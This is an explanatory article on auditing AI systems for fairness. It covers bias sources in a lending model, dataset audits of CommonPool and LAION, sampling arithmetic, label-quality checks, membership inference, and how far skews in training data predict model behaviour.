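# Auditing the data, code and design of AI systems for fairness

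## What gets inspected in an AI system, and what counts as fair

A fairness audit of an AI system is a systematic check of whether the system treats some groups of people worse than others, and by how much. Such audits often examine systems that screen job applicants, set loan terms, flag patients for extra care or choose what appears in a social media feed. Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer gathers examples, called the *training data*, and a training procedure adjusts a large collection of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the rule the finished model uses to reject an applicant, so anyone who suspects unfairness has to choose where to look, and may miss a fault that would be obvious elsewhere in the system.

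In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development measured racial discrimination in housing with *audit studies*. These field experiments compare how landlords or employers respond to applicants who differ, as nearly as possible, only in race. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Its opening case was SABRE, the American Airlines booking system that favoured the airline's own flights on travel agents' screens until US regulators made it disclose its ranking criteria in 1984. Later work focused on the stages before release. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers write a specification sheet, like the one that accompanies every electronic component, explaining why the data exist, what they contain and how the makers collected them.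 *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adapted practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance into a procedure that a company can run on its own product before launch. Datasheets caught on, at least among researchers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for them and a similar number for model cards, the companion documents that describe a model's performance and limits.

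### One lending model, from data to decision

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", the usual explanation for an unfair model, covers too many different faults to help anyone fix them, because the remedy depends on where the fault arose. They imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and the problem shrinks when she adds pictures of women. The other has a model that rates female job candidates too low. He adds records of women, but nothing changes, because the records consist of ratings that people gave to past candidates, and more of them only teach the model the same prejudice.

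The lender can first go wrong in *data collection*. Its files on past borrowers cover only people it accepted, and it has little data on applicants with no credit record or a "thin" one. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) relays the argument that conventional scores therefore penalize disadvantaged groups, including minorities. Suresh and Guttag call the shortage *representation bias*. It can arise even in a random sample, since a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples. There is good evidence that the problem is large in lending. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found US credit scores 7 to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income consumers, on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from repayers. In the study's economic model, this difference in information accounted for roughly half of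 the disparity in access to credit. Most of the difference came from the credit reports, and the study's own advanced machine learning models reproduced it, so a better algorithm would not have solved the lender's problem.

Complete and accurate records can also reflect unfairness. If one group has long earned less or paid higher interest, its repayment history will be worse, and a model trained on that history will reproduce the difference. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*.

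The next step is *labelling*, in which the lender marks each past loan as repaid or defaulted. The lender must decide how late a payment has to be before it counts as a default. Refused applicants have no label because they never got a loan, so some lenders guess the missing labels. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a method in which a simple statistical model labels the refused applicants it is most confident about, and the developer then deliberately adds more "bad" examples than "good" ones to the training data. There are sound statistical reasons for doing this, but an auditor ought to know that some of the defaults in the data are guesses about loans that were never made.

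The lender must also choose a *target*, the quantity the model learns to predict. This could be repayment, profit or the past decisions of loan officers. Choosing the loan officers' decisions repeats the mistake of the engineer with the job ratings. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. A lender can also leave race out of the model's inputs but let it back in through a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. The office alleged that Earnest used the average default rate of the applicant's college or university, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest settled, so these remain allegations.

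During *training*, the lender may fit one model to everyone even though the same fact means different things for different people. A short credit history may indicate a troubled borrower or just a recent immigrant. Suresh and Guttag call the resulting error *aggregation bias*. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of their framework, which adds *learning bias*, where modelling choices widen gaps in performance. For example, a procedure that minimises the average error can leave large errors on a small group. The lender may then miss these errors when it evaluates the model on past customers who resemble the training data more than they resemble next year's applicants.

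The trained model produces a probability of repayment, and someone has to pick the *cut-off* above which the lender approves a loan. This commercial decision also affects fairness. Where the data on a group are poor, the model has less evidence for scoring anyone in it very high or very low, so the group's scores bunch in the middle and a strict cut-off excludes more of its good borrowers.

The last thing to inspect is *deployment*. Loan officers may read the score in ways its designers never intended, or a tool built to assist people may end up deciding alone, as *ECHO* (2025) notes of such systems generally. Lenders can also apply rules outside the model. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest ran a three-stage process with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early; the Attorney General's Office said that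 one of these rules turned people away over immigration status. Even a flawless model can't help applicants who are rejected before it scores them. Applicants the lender refuses also leave no repayment record, so the next model's data has the same gap.

### Where an inspector can look

A *dataset audit* systematically examines what the training data contain, where they came from and whom they represent. The lender would count applicants with little credit history and find out which labels are guesses. Gebru and colleagues' questions are a reasonable template. They ask whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, how its makers checked that it was representative. They also ask whether the labels were observed directly or inferred, and whether the people in the dataset consented and can withdraw.

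A *design review* covers the target, the inputs, the training objective and the cut-off. It is the natural stage at which to catch an input such as a college default rate, before anyone is denied a loan because of it. A *code review* means reading and running the software that prepares the data, trains the model or applies its results. It could find a knockout rule outside the model, but it is unlikely to find an explicit instruction to discriminate. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm meets a particular set of data. They also noted that expert programmers disagreed in public about what one published portion of Reddit's ranking code did.

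An *output test* compares a system's results across groups without examining its inner workings. The auditor either feeds the system chosen inputs, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or collects its real decisions. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had never tested its models this way.

In *live review*, a person checks each recommendation before it takes effect and may override it. *User reports* are the complaints, ratings, appeals and corrections that come from people who use the system or are affected by its decisions. Both deal with single cases, which makes it hard to find unfairness between groups. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects one output, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch aggregate results over days or weeks, and they give group fairness as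 an example of what needs the aggregate view. A loan officer may notice an absurd refusal but cannot tell from one file at a time that one group's approval rate is far below another's, and a refused applicant has even less information.

### Who audits, and in what order

AI systems can be audited by the developer's own staff, by a firm the developer hires, or by outsiders such as academics, journalists and regulators. Staff see the most. They can examine training data and unfinished models, which companies tend to guard as trade secrets, and they can stop a bad product before release. But they share an employer with the people they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can slide into reputation management. Outsiders don't work for the developer, but they typically see only outputs, and only after release. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's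 *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), contrasts this with financial auditing, where the audited company has to hand over its records. AI audits usually proceed without the company's cooperation. A hired firm falls between staff and outsiders, since it is paid by the developer and sees what the developer agrees to show.

A complete audit involves scoping, access, testing, reporting, repair and retesting, whoever conducts it. Raji and colleagues give the most detailed account of this process inside a company. The auditors first establish what the system is for and whom it could hurt. Then they work out who built each part and gather the documents, and they may ask the team to write any that are missing. Their access limits what they can test. They cannot test everything, so they use a technique from safety engineering, listing the ways the system might fail and starting with the failures that are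 both likely and severe.

The audit report leads to a repair plan, which can include not releasing the product. Raji and colleagues give two invented clients as examples. One has a photo booth that triggers on smiles but misses those of some groups. It can release the booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and making some changes to the rest of the product. The other may have to delay or abandon its tool for screening reports of child abuse.

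Retesting is the easiest step to skip, but without it nobody knows whether the repair worked. Metaxa recalls a lawyer negotiating a settlement with a large social media platform over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The platform had told him it could neither reduce the bias nor track improvement over time. Metaxa told him improvement was possible and described the repeated evaluations he should demand as proof.

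### Three measures, one set of decisions

All of this assumes the auditor knows what a fair result would look like. There are several definitions of fairness, and the same decisions can be fair under one and unfair under another.

The simplest fairness measure compares how often each group receives a favorable decision. The *selection ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has declared to rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Analysts still use it as a rule of thumb and apply the same arithmetic to loans.

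*Equal error rates* require the system to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every group, and the same share of those who would not. *Equal accuracy among those approved* takes the lender's perspective and requires that the same share of borrowers in each group repay.

In a hypothetical example, a model reviews loan applications from two groups of 100 people. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 40 in group B. The model approves some applicants from each group.

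| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 2 | 3 |
| Share of good applicants approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of bad applicants approved | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 35% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 96% | 91% |

The error rates match exactly. The selection ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Accuracy among those approved is unequal as well: about 9% of B's borrowers default, against 4% of A's. (With counts this small, two defaults against three could be luck, so read the table as standing for much larger groups.)

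This conflict comes from the groups' different repayment rates, not from a bug. If a model approves a share *t* of the applicants who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not, a group's approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that would repay. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*, which here is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15 percentage points. The gap closes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves good and bad applicants equally often, which would make it useless. A perfect model would approve 60 people in A and 40 in B, a ratio of 0.67, so it would fail the four-fifths rule by more than the flawed model does.

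The lender could reach 0.80 by approving five more people in B. If four of those five repaid, the model would be approving 90% of the applicants in B who would repay and nearly 7% of those who would not, and the error rates would no longer match.

The table also contains numbers that no real lender has, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate the selection ratio and the repayment rate among its borrowers, but any claim about equal error rates depends on guesses about everyone else. None of the measures explains why only 40 people in B would repay. If the reason is that lenders have charged B more for the same loans, then whether people in B would repay is partly a result of unfair treatment, and finding that out requires examining the data and the target.

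So an auditor has to state the measure before testing, because one who picks it after seeing the results can reach whichever verdict suits the client. From this table, the lender can truthfully report equal error rates, a critic can truthfully report a ratio of 0.70, and someone else can observe that B's borrowers default twice as often and conclude that the model is too lenient with B. The auditor also has to decide in advance which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough, and they concede that the field has no settled standard to offer them. The choice of measure should depend on how the system is used. Suresh and Guttag's example is that predictions independent of group membership may make sense in hiring, where the law forbids weighing gender or ethnicity, but not in medicine, where both can matter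 for understanding a patient's symptoms.

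## How a training dataset is audited

One analyst could read a fair part of the lender's file of past borrowers, but nobody has read the datasets behind image generators and language models, which hold billions of items that software copied from the web. An audit at that scale starts with provenance, the record of where the data came from and what was done to it before it reached the dataset. The auditor then draws a random sample, labels it with software, corrects the labels by hand and counts the items under each label. Some content is too rare to turn up in a sample of any practical size, so the auditor also searches the full index for it. The audit produces an estimate with a margin of error, and somebody then has to decide whether to remove the bad items or document them.

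Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from one dataset, CommonPool. It contains 12.8 billion captioned images and was released in 2023 for research on models that connect pictures with text. CommonPool succeeded LAION-5B, which helped to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the two datasets overlap heavily. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) puts downloads of CommonPool and its smaller subsets at 2.2 million.

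### Provenance and consent

CommonPool's makers started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web, using snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They extracted each image's address and the text attached to it, downloaded the images, and discarded those that software flagged as explicit or toxic. They published a table of the addresses and captions, without the images. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from the original sites, so people who do this in different years get different data. When Hong and colleagues tried in April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. An auditor now can't inspect exactly the data that a model from 2023 learned from.

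The owners' consent to any of this is harder to establish, because owners object in many different ways. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for copyright notices in captions, in text visible inside the images and in the hidden metadata that cameras and editing programs attach to a file. In a subset of 128 million items, they found 1.22 million notices among those with English captions, which scales to about 122 million in the whole dataset. Few items had notices in more than one of these places, and a search of captions alone would have found 8% of the total.

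The same team read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites that prohibit scraping, the automated copying of content in bulk. Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors they want to keep out. Of the images from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that barred it completely. These bans don't stop anyone from downloading CommonPool, because the standard download script doesn't check robots.txt.

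The dataset's format limits this part of the audit. CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not the address of the page where the image appeared. Many sites store their images with outside hosting companies, so the file address can lead to the terms of service of a company like Amazon, which reveal little about what the photographer wanted. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page address, which would take almost no extra effort and make many more of these checks possible.

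### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a share *p* of the items in a dataset has some fault, and an auditor draws *n* items at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of drawing at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To make that chance 95%, the auditor needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. If one item in 10,000 has the fault, the auditor therefore needs about 30,000 draws.

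A dataset can contain examples of something even when a random sample of it has none. By the same formula, if *n* draws produce no hits, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Hong and colleagues randomly sampled 12.8 million items, a thousandth of CommonPool. If they had looked for some type of item and found none, the bound would have been 3 in 12.8 million, and the full dataset could still have contained about 3,000 examples.

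Even that figure assumes that the auditor recognises every example in the sample. If the detection software catches only a share *r* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*rn*), so a tool that misses half would allow for as many as 6,000. The formula also assumes independent draws. Similar web content is often grouped together, so an auditor who samples whole websites or archive files may have far less information than they would from the same number of items drawn independently.

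When a sample contains *k* rare items, the 95% margin of error on that count is roughly 2√*k*. This matters for fairness because small groups yield small counts. In a sample of 30,000, a group that makes up 0.1% of the data will supply about 30 items, give or take 11, which is too few to learn much about how the data portray the group. The auditor has to sample that group separately to get more items.

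### Labelling by machine and by hand

Hong and colleagues' audit shows why labelling needs both software and people. The team extracted the text inside the images and ran it, along with the captions, through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects names, card numbers and other personal information. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for financial accounts, so the team checked flagged images by hand before counting them.

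Their search for résumés and cover letters started with keywords, which matched 3,770 items. Of these, 3,634 still downloaded, and 805 showed a legible document that didn't look like a template or an invented person. The researchers then looked for each person online and required at least three matching facts, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168. Scaling up by a thousand gives 168,000 for the full dataset, with a 95% interval from 136,000 to 200,000. (The interval is a little wider than 2√*k* implies because the researchers adjusted it for making several estimates at once.)

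Some of the résumés disclosed disability, race or children's birth dates. The sample also contained passports, driver's licences, social security numbers and credit cards with their security codes. The researchers found 142 items that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Many came from news articles, whose subjects had presumably agreed to an interview but did not know they were contributing to a training set.

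The audit also tested CommonPool's main privacy protection. By default, the download script blurs every face marked by SCRFD, a free detection algorithm. Hong and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which only Rekognition detected a face. Checking by hand, they confirmed human faces in 854 of these; the rest were drawings or mistakes. They estimate that 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset contain a face that the script leaves unblurred, although most are tiny.

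The faces SCRFD missed were darker on average than those it detected, and Rekognition estimated that they were younger. Lighting as well as skin tone can make a face look dark in a photograph, and Rekognition's age estimates have their own biases. Still, other researchers have found that face detectors work less well on some skin tones, so the privacy protection may be weaker for some groups. Settling the question would require a sample with reliable skin-tone labels.

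Hong and colleagues present all their totals as lower bounds. Their text analysis covered only English. Presidio misses personal details that don't follow a pattern, the keyword search misses résumés that don't use the expected words, and comparing the two detectors can't reveal a face that both missed. Dead links and duplicated images may also make the sample differ from the full dataset.

A detector can do much worse on data unlike its test set, as Lee and colleagues found with a watermark detector. Its precision on a standard benchmark was 97%, meaning that 97% of the images it flagged had a watermark. On 955 random images from CommonPool, its precision was 43%, and it found only about half of the watermarks. Precision fell partly because only 11% of the CommonPool images had watermarks, compared with half of the benchmark images. When watermarks are rarer, false alarms make up more of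 what a detector flags. An auditor should therefore hand-label a few hundred items from the dataset being audited before trusting any published accuracy figure.

### Counting groups and what surrounds them

A fairness audit has to check who appears in a dataset as well as look for faults. *SoUnD Framework*, by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, organises the work around three questions: who is in the data, what content is there, and how the two are associated. To answer the first question for text, an auditor might count pronouns, dialects and words that name social groups. For images, the usual categories are perceived age, gender expression and skin tone. The second question covers topics such as sex and violence, along with where and when the material was published.

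The associations can reveal problems that a headcount would miss, since a group may appear often enough but mainly beside sexual or violent material. There are too many possible combinations to test them all, so Díaz and colleagues advise starting with general questions, such as whether the data depict people at all, and narrowing from there. Whether a model reproduces such associations is a separate question, which the next section examines using a demographic study of LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B.

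Most image counts depend on another model's guesses, which may be wrong more often for some groups. Díaz and colleagues ask auditors to record whether each analysis reads the data directly or relies on such a classifier. They also note that the work takes more effort outside English and Western data, where the tools are poorer. Lists of names can also cover some groups better than others. Hong and colleagues found that most of the celebrity mentions in their sample referred to Americans and Britons, but their main list contained people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, so the result partly reflects whom Wikipedia's editors write about.

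### Searching the whole index

An auditor can find rare content without an enormous sample by indexing the whole dataset. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built such an index for about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text that a Swiss project had selected for training a language model. Their inverted index works like the index of a book, listing every term along with the documents and positions where it occurs. Indexing the German portion took about eight hours on a Swiss supercomputer. Most kinds of search took less than a fifth of a second on average, though searches that allowed for misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds in German.

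Earlier audits of web text had examined only samples. One covered 1% of the files in a Common Crawl archive, and another covered a million pages. Samples of that size are more than enough to measure common problems. Previous studies estimated that 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech, and a few thousand random pages would be enough to confirm such a rate. An index is more useful for finding every copy of one person's address or one defamatory claim.

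Someone still has to read the search hits to judge whether they are harmful. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched English web text for "vaccines cause autism" and found both pages that made the claim and pages that refuted it. A search for "transtrenders", a hostile term for people accused of faking a transgender identity, returned an essay against using the word and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend. A developer who deleted every hit would also remove arguments against the prejudice. The project shows that searching at this scale is affordable, but it ran only trial searches and did not estimate how much harmful text the Swiss data contain. Searching an index also finds only what somebody thinks to look for, while a person reading a random sample may notice a problem nobody expected.

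Images need a different kind of search, such as hashing, which computes a short fingerprint for each image and compares it with the fingerprints of images already known to be illegal. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, used this method to search the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). It identified more than 1,000 such images after evaluating only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

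LAION-5B indexed about 5.8 billion images. If 1,000 of them were illegal, a random sample of a million would have had about a 16% chance of including at least one. Matching images' fingerprints against those of known abuse images solves that problem, but it can't find abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

### Checking what the labels are worth

Many datasets come with labels that people have already supplied, and an auditor needs to know how far to trust those labels. For *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru examined 21 resources in August 2026 that developers use to train or test models on harmful content. They looked at Hausa, Swahili and French. They filled in a 31-field form for each language in each resource, 25 "slices" in all, and checked the answers against the published methods, the online repository and the files that could be downloaded.

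The last check found faults that descriptions alone would not have revealed. One repository listed 17,150 labelled Hausa tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. Another resource described 986 Hausa prompts, but its creators had released only 300. In two cases, material that sounded as if native speakers had written it was machine-translated from English.

The usual check on labels is to have several people label the same items and measure how often they agree. Only six of the 25 slices came with such a figure for the language concerned. Five of the six used kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.75 for one set of Hausa tweets to 0.13 for a set of Kenyan posts that annotators sorted into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories more than the annotators, which seems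 right because the Kenyan project recruited local fact-checkers and was among the most careful in the audit. A model trained on those labels would learn distinctions that trained local people couldn't draw consistently.

The same pool of Swahili tweets also appears in four of the datasets under different labels, so a developer who tests a model on two of them hasn't run two independent tests. The audit includes a rare controlled comparison, from a project that translated material into Hausa and Swahili by the same process and scored the quality of both, with 70 as the pass mark. The Swahili policy documents scored 93 and the Hausa ones scored 66, but the project still released the Hausa documents.

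How widely a language is used online doesn't fully explain the gaps. The audit found no misinformation data for French but found some for Swahili, because researchers studying an election had collected it from native speakers. The most serious gap is in Hausa, where none of the audited resources labels content about self-harm. The auditors' ratings deserve some caution because only one person rated each slice, so agreement between raters could not be measured. However, each rating comes with a written reason, and the team jointly reviewed the doubtful ones.

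### Removing or documenting what turns up

After the Stanford report, LAION told Fortune (2023) that it had taken its datasets down "in an abundance of caution". In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the images that investigators had detected. Like any such repair, the new version didn't change models already trained on the old one or copies that people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had the illegal images as well, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

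The parties involved also tend to leave responsibility for sensitive data to one another. Hong and colleagues report that one of LAION-5B's makers told a person who had found their own medical records in the dataset to take the matter up with the website hosting the images. CommonPool's makers warned in their documentation that sensitive data were "highly likely" to be present and said that the dataset was for research. But they released the table under a licence that allows commercial use, so the warning helps careful developers without restraining others.

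Removing data can also make a dataset unsuitable for later uses. Onuoha and colleagues give the example of a collection of African-language tweets built for studying sentiment. Its creators had deleted offensive posts, but other researchers later used it to study offensive speech. Auditors should therefore record what they remove, how much of it and by what rule, so that later users can tell whether something is missing because it was deleted or because it never occurred.

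### When the developer won't disclose the data

Outsiders usually can't access a model's training data, but they can audit a related public dataset. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, reasoning that it overlaps with the data used to train well-known image generators. Outsiders can also try to make a model reproduce its training examples, and researchers have extracted more than a thousand images from image generators this way. A near-exact copy is strong evidence that the original was in the training data, but failing to extract an image doesn't show that it was absent.

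A third approach, *membership inference*, tests whether a text is unusually easy for a model to predict. Language models assign a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities tend to be higher in text the model has trained on, though the difference is usually small. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) describe a way to combine many of these weak signals while controlling the rate of false positives.

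The procedure splits each document into chunks and computes several measures for each. One is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Another uses only the least predictable tokens, where a model that has never seen the text should do worst. A logistic regression, fitted on documents that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data, combines the measures into one score. The auditor then compares each chunk's score with the scores of *N* chunks known not to have been in the training data. If *b* of those score at least as high, the chunk gets a *p*-value of (1 + *b*)/(*N* + 1). A small *p*-value suggests that the chunk was in the training data.

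A long document may show signs of having been in the training data in only a passage or two, and a plain average would hide them. Niu and colleagues instead average cot(π*p*) over the chunks, a function that is zero at *p* = 0.5 and rises steeply as *p* approaches zero. If a document has seven chunks at 0.5 and one at 0.001, the last chunk adds about 318 to the sum, and the document's score is about 40. Averaging 1 − *p* would give 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The auditor then ranks the document's score against those of a separate set of known non-members to get a *p*-value for the whole document.

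Two further tests apply to a collection, such as a publisher's archive. The first checks whether its scores as a group differ from those of known non-members. The second identifies individual documents. It sorts the *m* documents from lowest to highest *p*-value, finds the largest rank *r* at which the *p*-value is no more than *qr*/*m*, and flags every document up to that rank as a member. Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of non-members among the flagged documents is at most *q*, which Niu and colleagues set at 10%.

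Researchers tested the method on models whose training data they knew. The collections in the lower half of the table held 30 to 100 documents, half of which had been in the training data.

| | Scientific papers, main training | Synthetic text, later fine-tuning | Medical questions and answers, later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents caught, with 1% of others wrongly flagged | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
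| Training documents caught, with 5% of others wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 39.0% | 82.1% |
| Collections flagged as a whole | about 75–100% | 97–100% | 100% |
| Training documents named individually | under 10% | under a third | about 75% |

So a publisher could often show that a model had trained on its archive but could name only a few of the articles, if any. Text from fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, was generally easier to detect, possibly because the fine-tuned models had been trained on it two to ten times. For the scientific papers, the method is clearly better than perplexity alone, which caught 4.2% at the stricter setting, but it still misses most of the text used in training.

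The error guarantees depend on the known non-members resembling the documents under suspicion. Texts published after a model's release can serve as non-members because the model can't have trained on them, but they differ from the suspect documents in date and subject, and the test may detect those differences instead of membership in the training data. When Niu and colleagues filled the medical comparison set with unusually long answers, false accusations rose above the 10% limit in collections with few true members.

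The method also requires the probability of every token in a submitted text, which a chat window does not provide. For fine-tuned models, the auditor must also query the original version. The models in these trials had roughly 3 to 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so the detection rates may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Membership tests only work on texts the auditor already has, which is their bigger limitation for fairness audits. An auditor can use them to show that a particular medical record or newspaper archive went into a model, but not to count how many people in the training data belong to a given group or to find out who was left out. For that, an outsider needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels disclosure.

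## How far the data predict what the model does

A fairness audit of a dataset is most useful if the skews it finds carry over to the finished model. Researchers used to have few ways to check this for web images, because the large datasets had no record of who appeared in the pictures. They examined small subsets or compared models with outside figures such as US labour statistics. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, created such a record for a public dataset of 400 million captioned images and compared it with the behaviour of models trained on the same or similar data.

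### Who appears beside which words

The team had recovered about 376 million of the images. Software drew a box around every person it detected, and the team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, where gender is hard to judge. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of them, and the team used the boxes on which the models agreed to train a classifier that labelled the rest. The labels describe how a person looks, which may differ from how that person identifies.

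Two people checked 648 of the images. The classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.65. Perceived race is partly subjective, so a better classifier wouldn't raise these figures much. Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes show no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

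Girrbach and colleagues then retrieved every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset. Among the crime-related images, the share of men was 57% higher, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were between 13% and 20% higher, while those of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

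A word search doesn't distinguish pictures of suspects from pictures of victims or lawyers, so these figures don't measure how many captions describe the person pictured as a suspect. But a model trained to match pictures with captions learns which words and faces occur together, whatever the reason.

### Comparing the data with the model

To test whether models reproduce such patterns, the team studied gender using thousands of words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions that contained it, kept the images showing only women or only men, and measured the skew in the data as the share that showed women. They dropped words with fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 from their main list.

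The researchers measured the skew in two kinds of model. CLIP models turn each image and text into a vector, or list of numbers, and score how well an image and a text match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For each word, the researchers subtracted the average score with pictures of men from the average score with pictures of women, then divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a picture of a" sailor, homeowner and so on, aimed for 100 usable images per word, and calculated the share that showed women.

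They then fitted a straight line to predict each word's skew in the model from its skew in the data. They measured the fit with *R*², which equals 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is a word's skew in the model, *ŷ* is the line's prediction and *ȳ* is the average over all words. An *R*² of 1 means every word falls on the line, and an *R*² of 0 means the line predicts no better than always guessing the average. For CLIP, *R*² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs the team used to probe the model. It was highest with photographs from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63.

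This is strong evidence that an auditor can predict which words a model will associate with men or with women by counting words and faces, but not how strong the associations will be. Suppose women make up 40%, 45% and 60% of the pictures for three words in the data, and a model doubles every word's distance from 50%, producing 30%, 40% and 70%. Plotted against each other, the two sets of figures lie exactly on a line, so *R*² is 1. It would also be 1 for a model that halved every skew, or for one that showed ten points fewer women for every word. To find out whether a model amplifies a skew, an auditor has to look at the slope and height of the line. In Girrbach and colleagues' result, the line accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation between words. They summarise this as predicting 60 to 70% of gender bias, which readers could easily take to mean that the data account for that share of the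 bias itself.

A good fit also does not establish cause. The two versions of Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for their training data. A direct test would retrain the same model on rebalanced data to see whether its skew changes, but this is expensive. The results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The effect on models of the audit's most lopsided figures, which link Middle Eastern and Black people with crime words, therefore remains unmeasured.

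Earlier work shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) found that Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify the gender skew of occupations in its training data considerably, mostly because the captions and the test prompts were worded differently. Captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts did not. If people caption a picture of a woman "female mechanic" and a picture of a man just "mechanic", then "mechanic" alone refers mostly to men, and a model that draws men for it is following its captions. The amplification shrank drastically when the researchers compared prompts with similarly worded captions. Girrbach and colleagues' count of every caption containing a word may have the same problem, which is another reason not to read it as a measure of amplification.

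Steed and colleagues (2022) found that reducing the bias of language models before fine-tuning them for a particular task did little to make the resulting classifiers less discriminatory. The fine-tuning data explained the remaining disparities better than the models' earlier bias did. An auditor with limited time should therefore probably start with the fine-tuning data, which are also far smaller and easier to read than the general text used for pre-training.

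### Testing tables of data before training

A lender's records are more orderly than web images, and a developer can compute a fairness measure from them before training a model. Before training, the lender might compare the share of loans repaid in each group, and after training, the share of applicants approved in each group. If the two measures always rose and fell together, the check before training would make many of the later checks unnecessary.

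Shome, Cruz and Van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, tested whether fairness measured in the training data predicts fairness in the trained model. They used two fairness measures, four kinds of model and five real-world datasets, across 1,600 rounds of training and evaluation. When the make-up of the training data changed, the measures before and after training moved together. They suggest using the measurements taken before training as an early warning in systems that retrain regularly, where a shift in incoming data could make the next model less fair.

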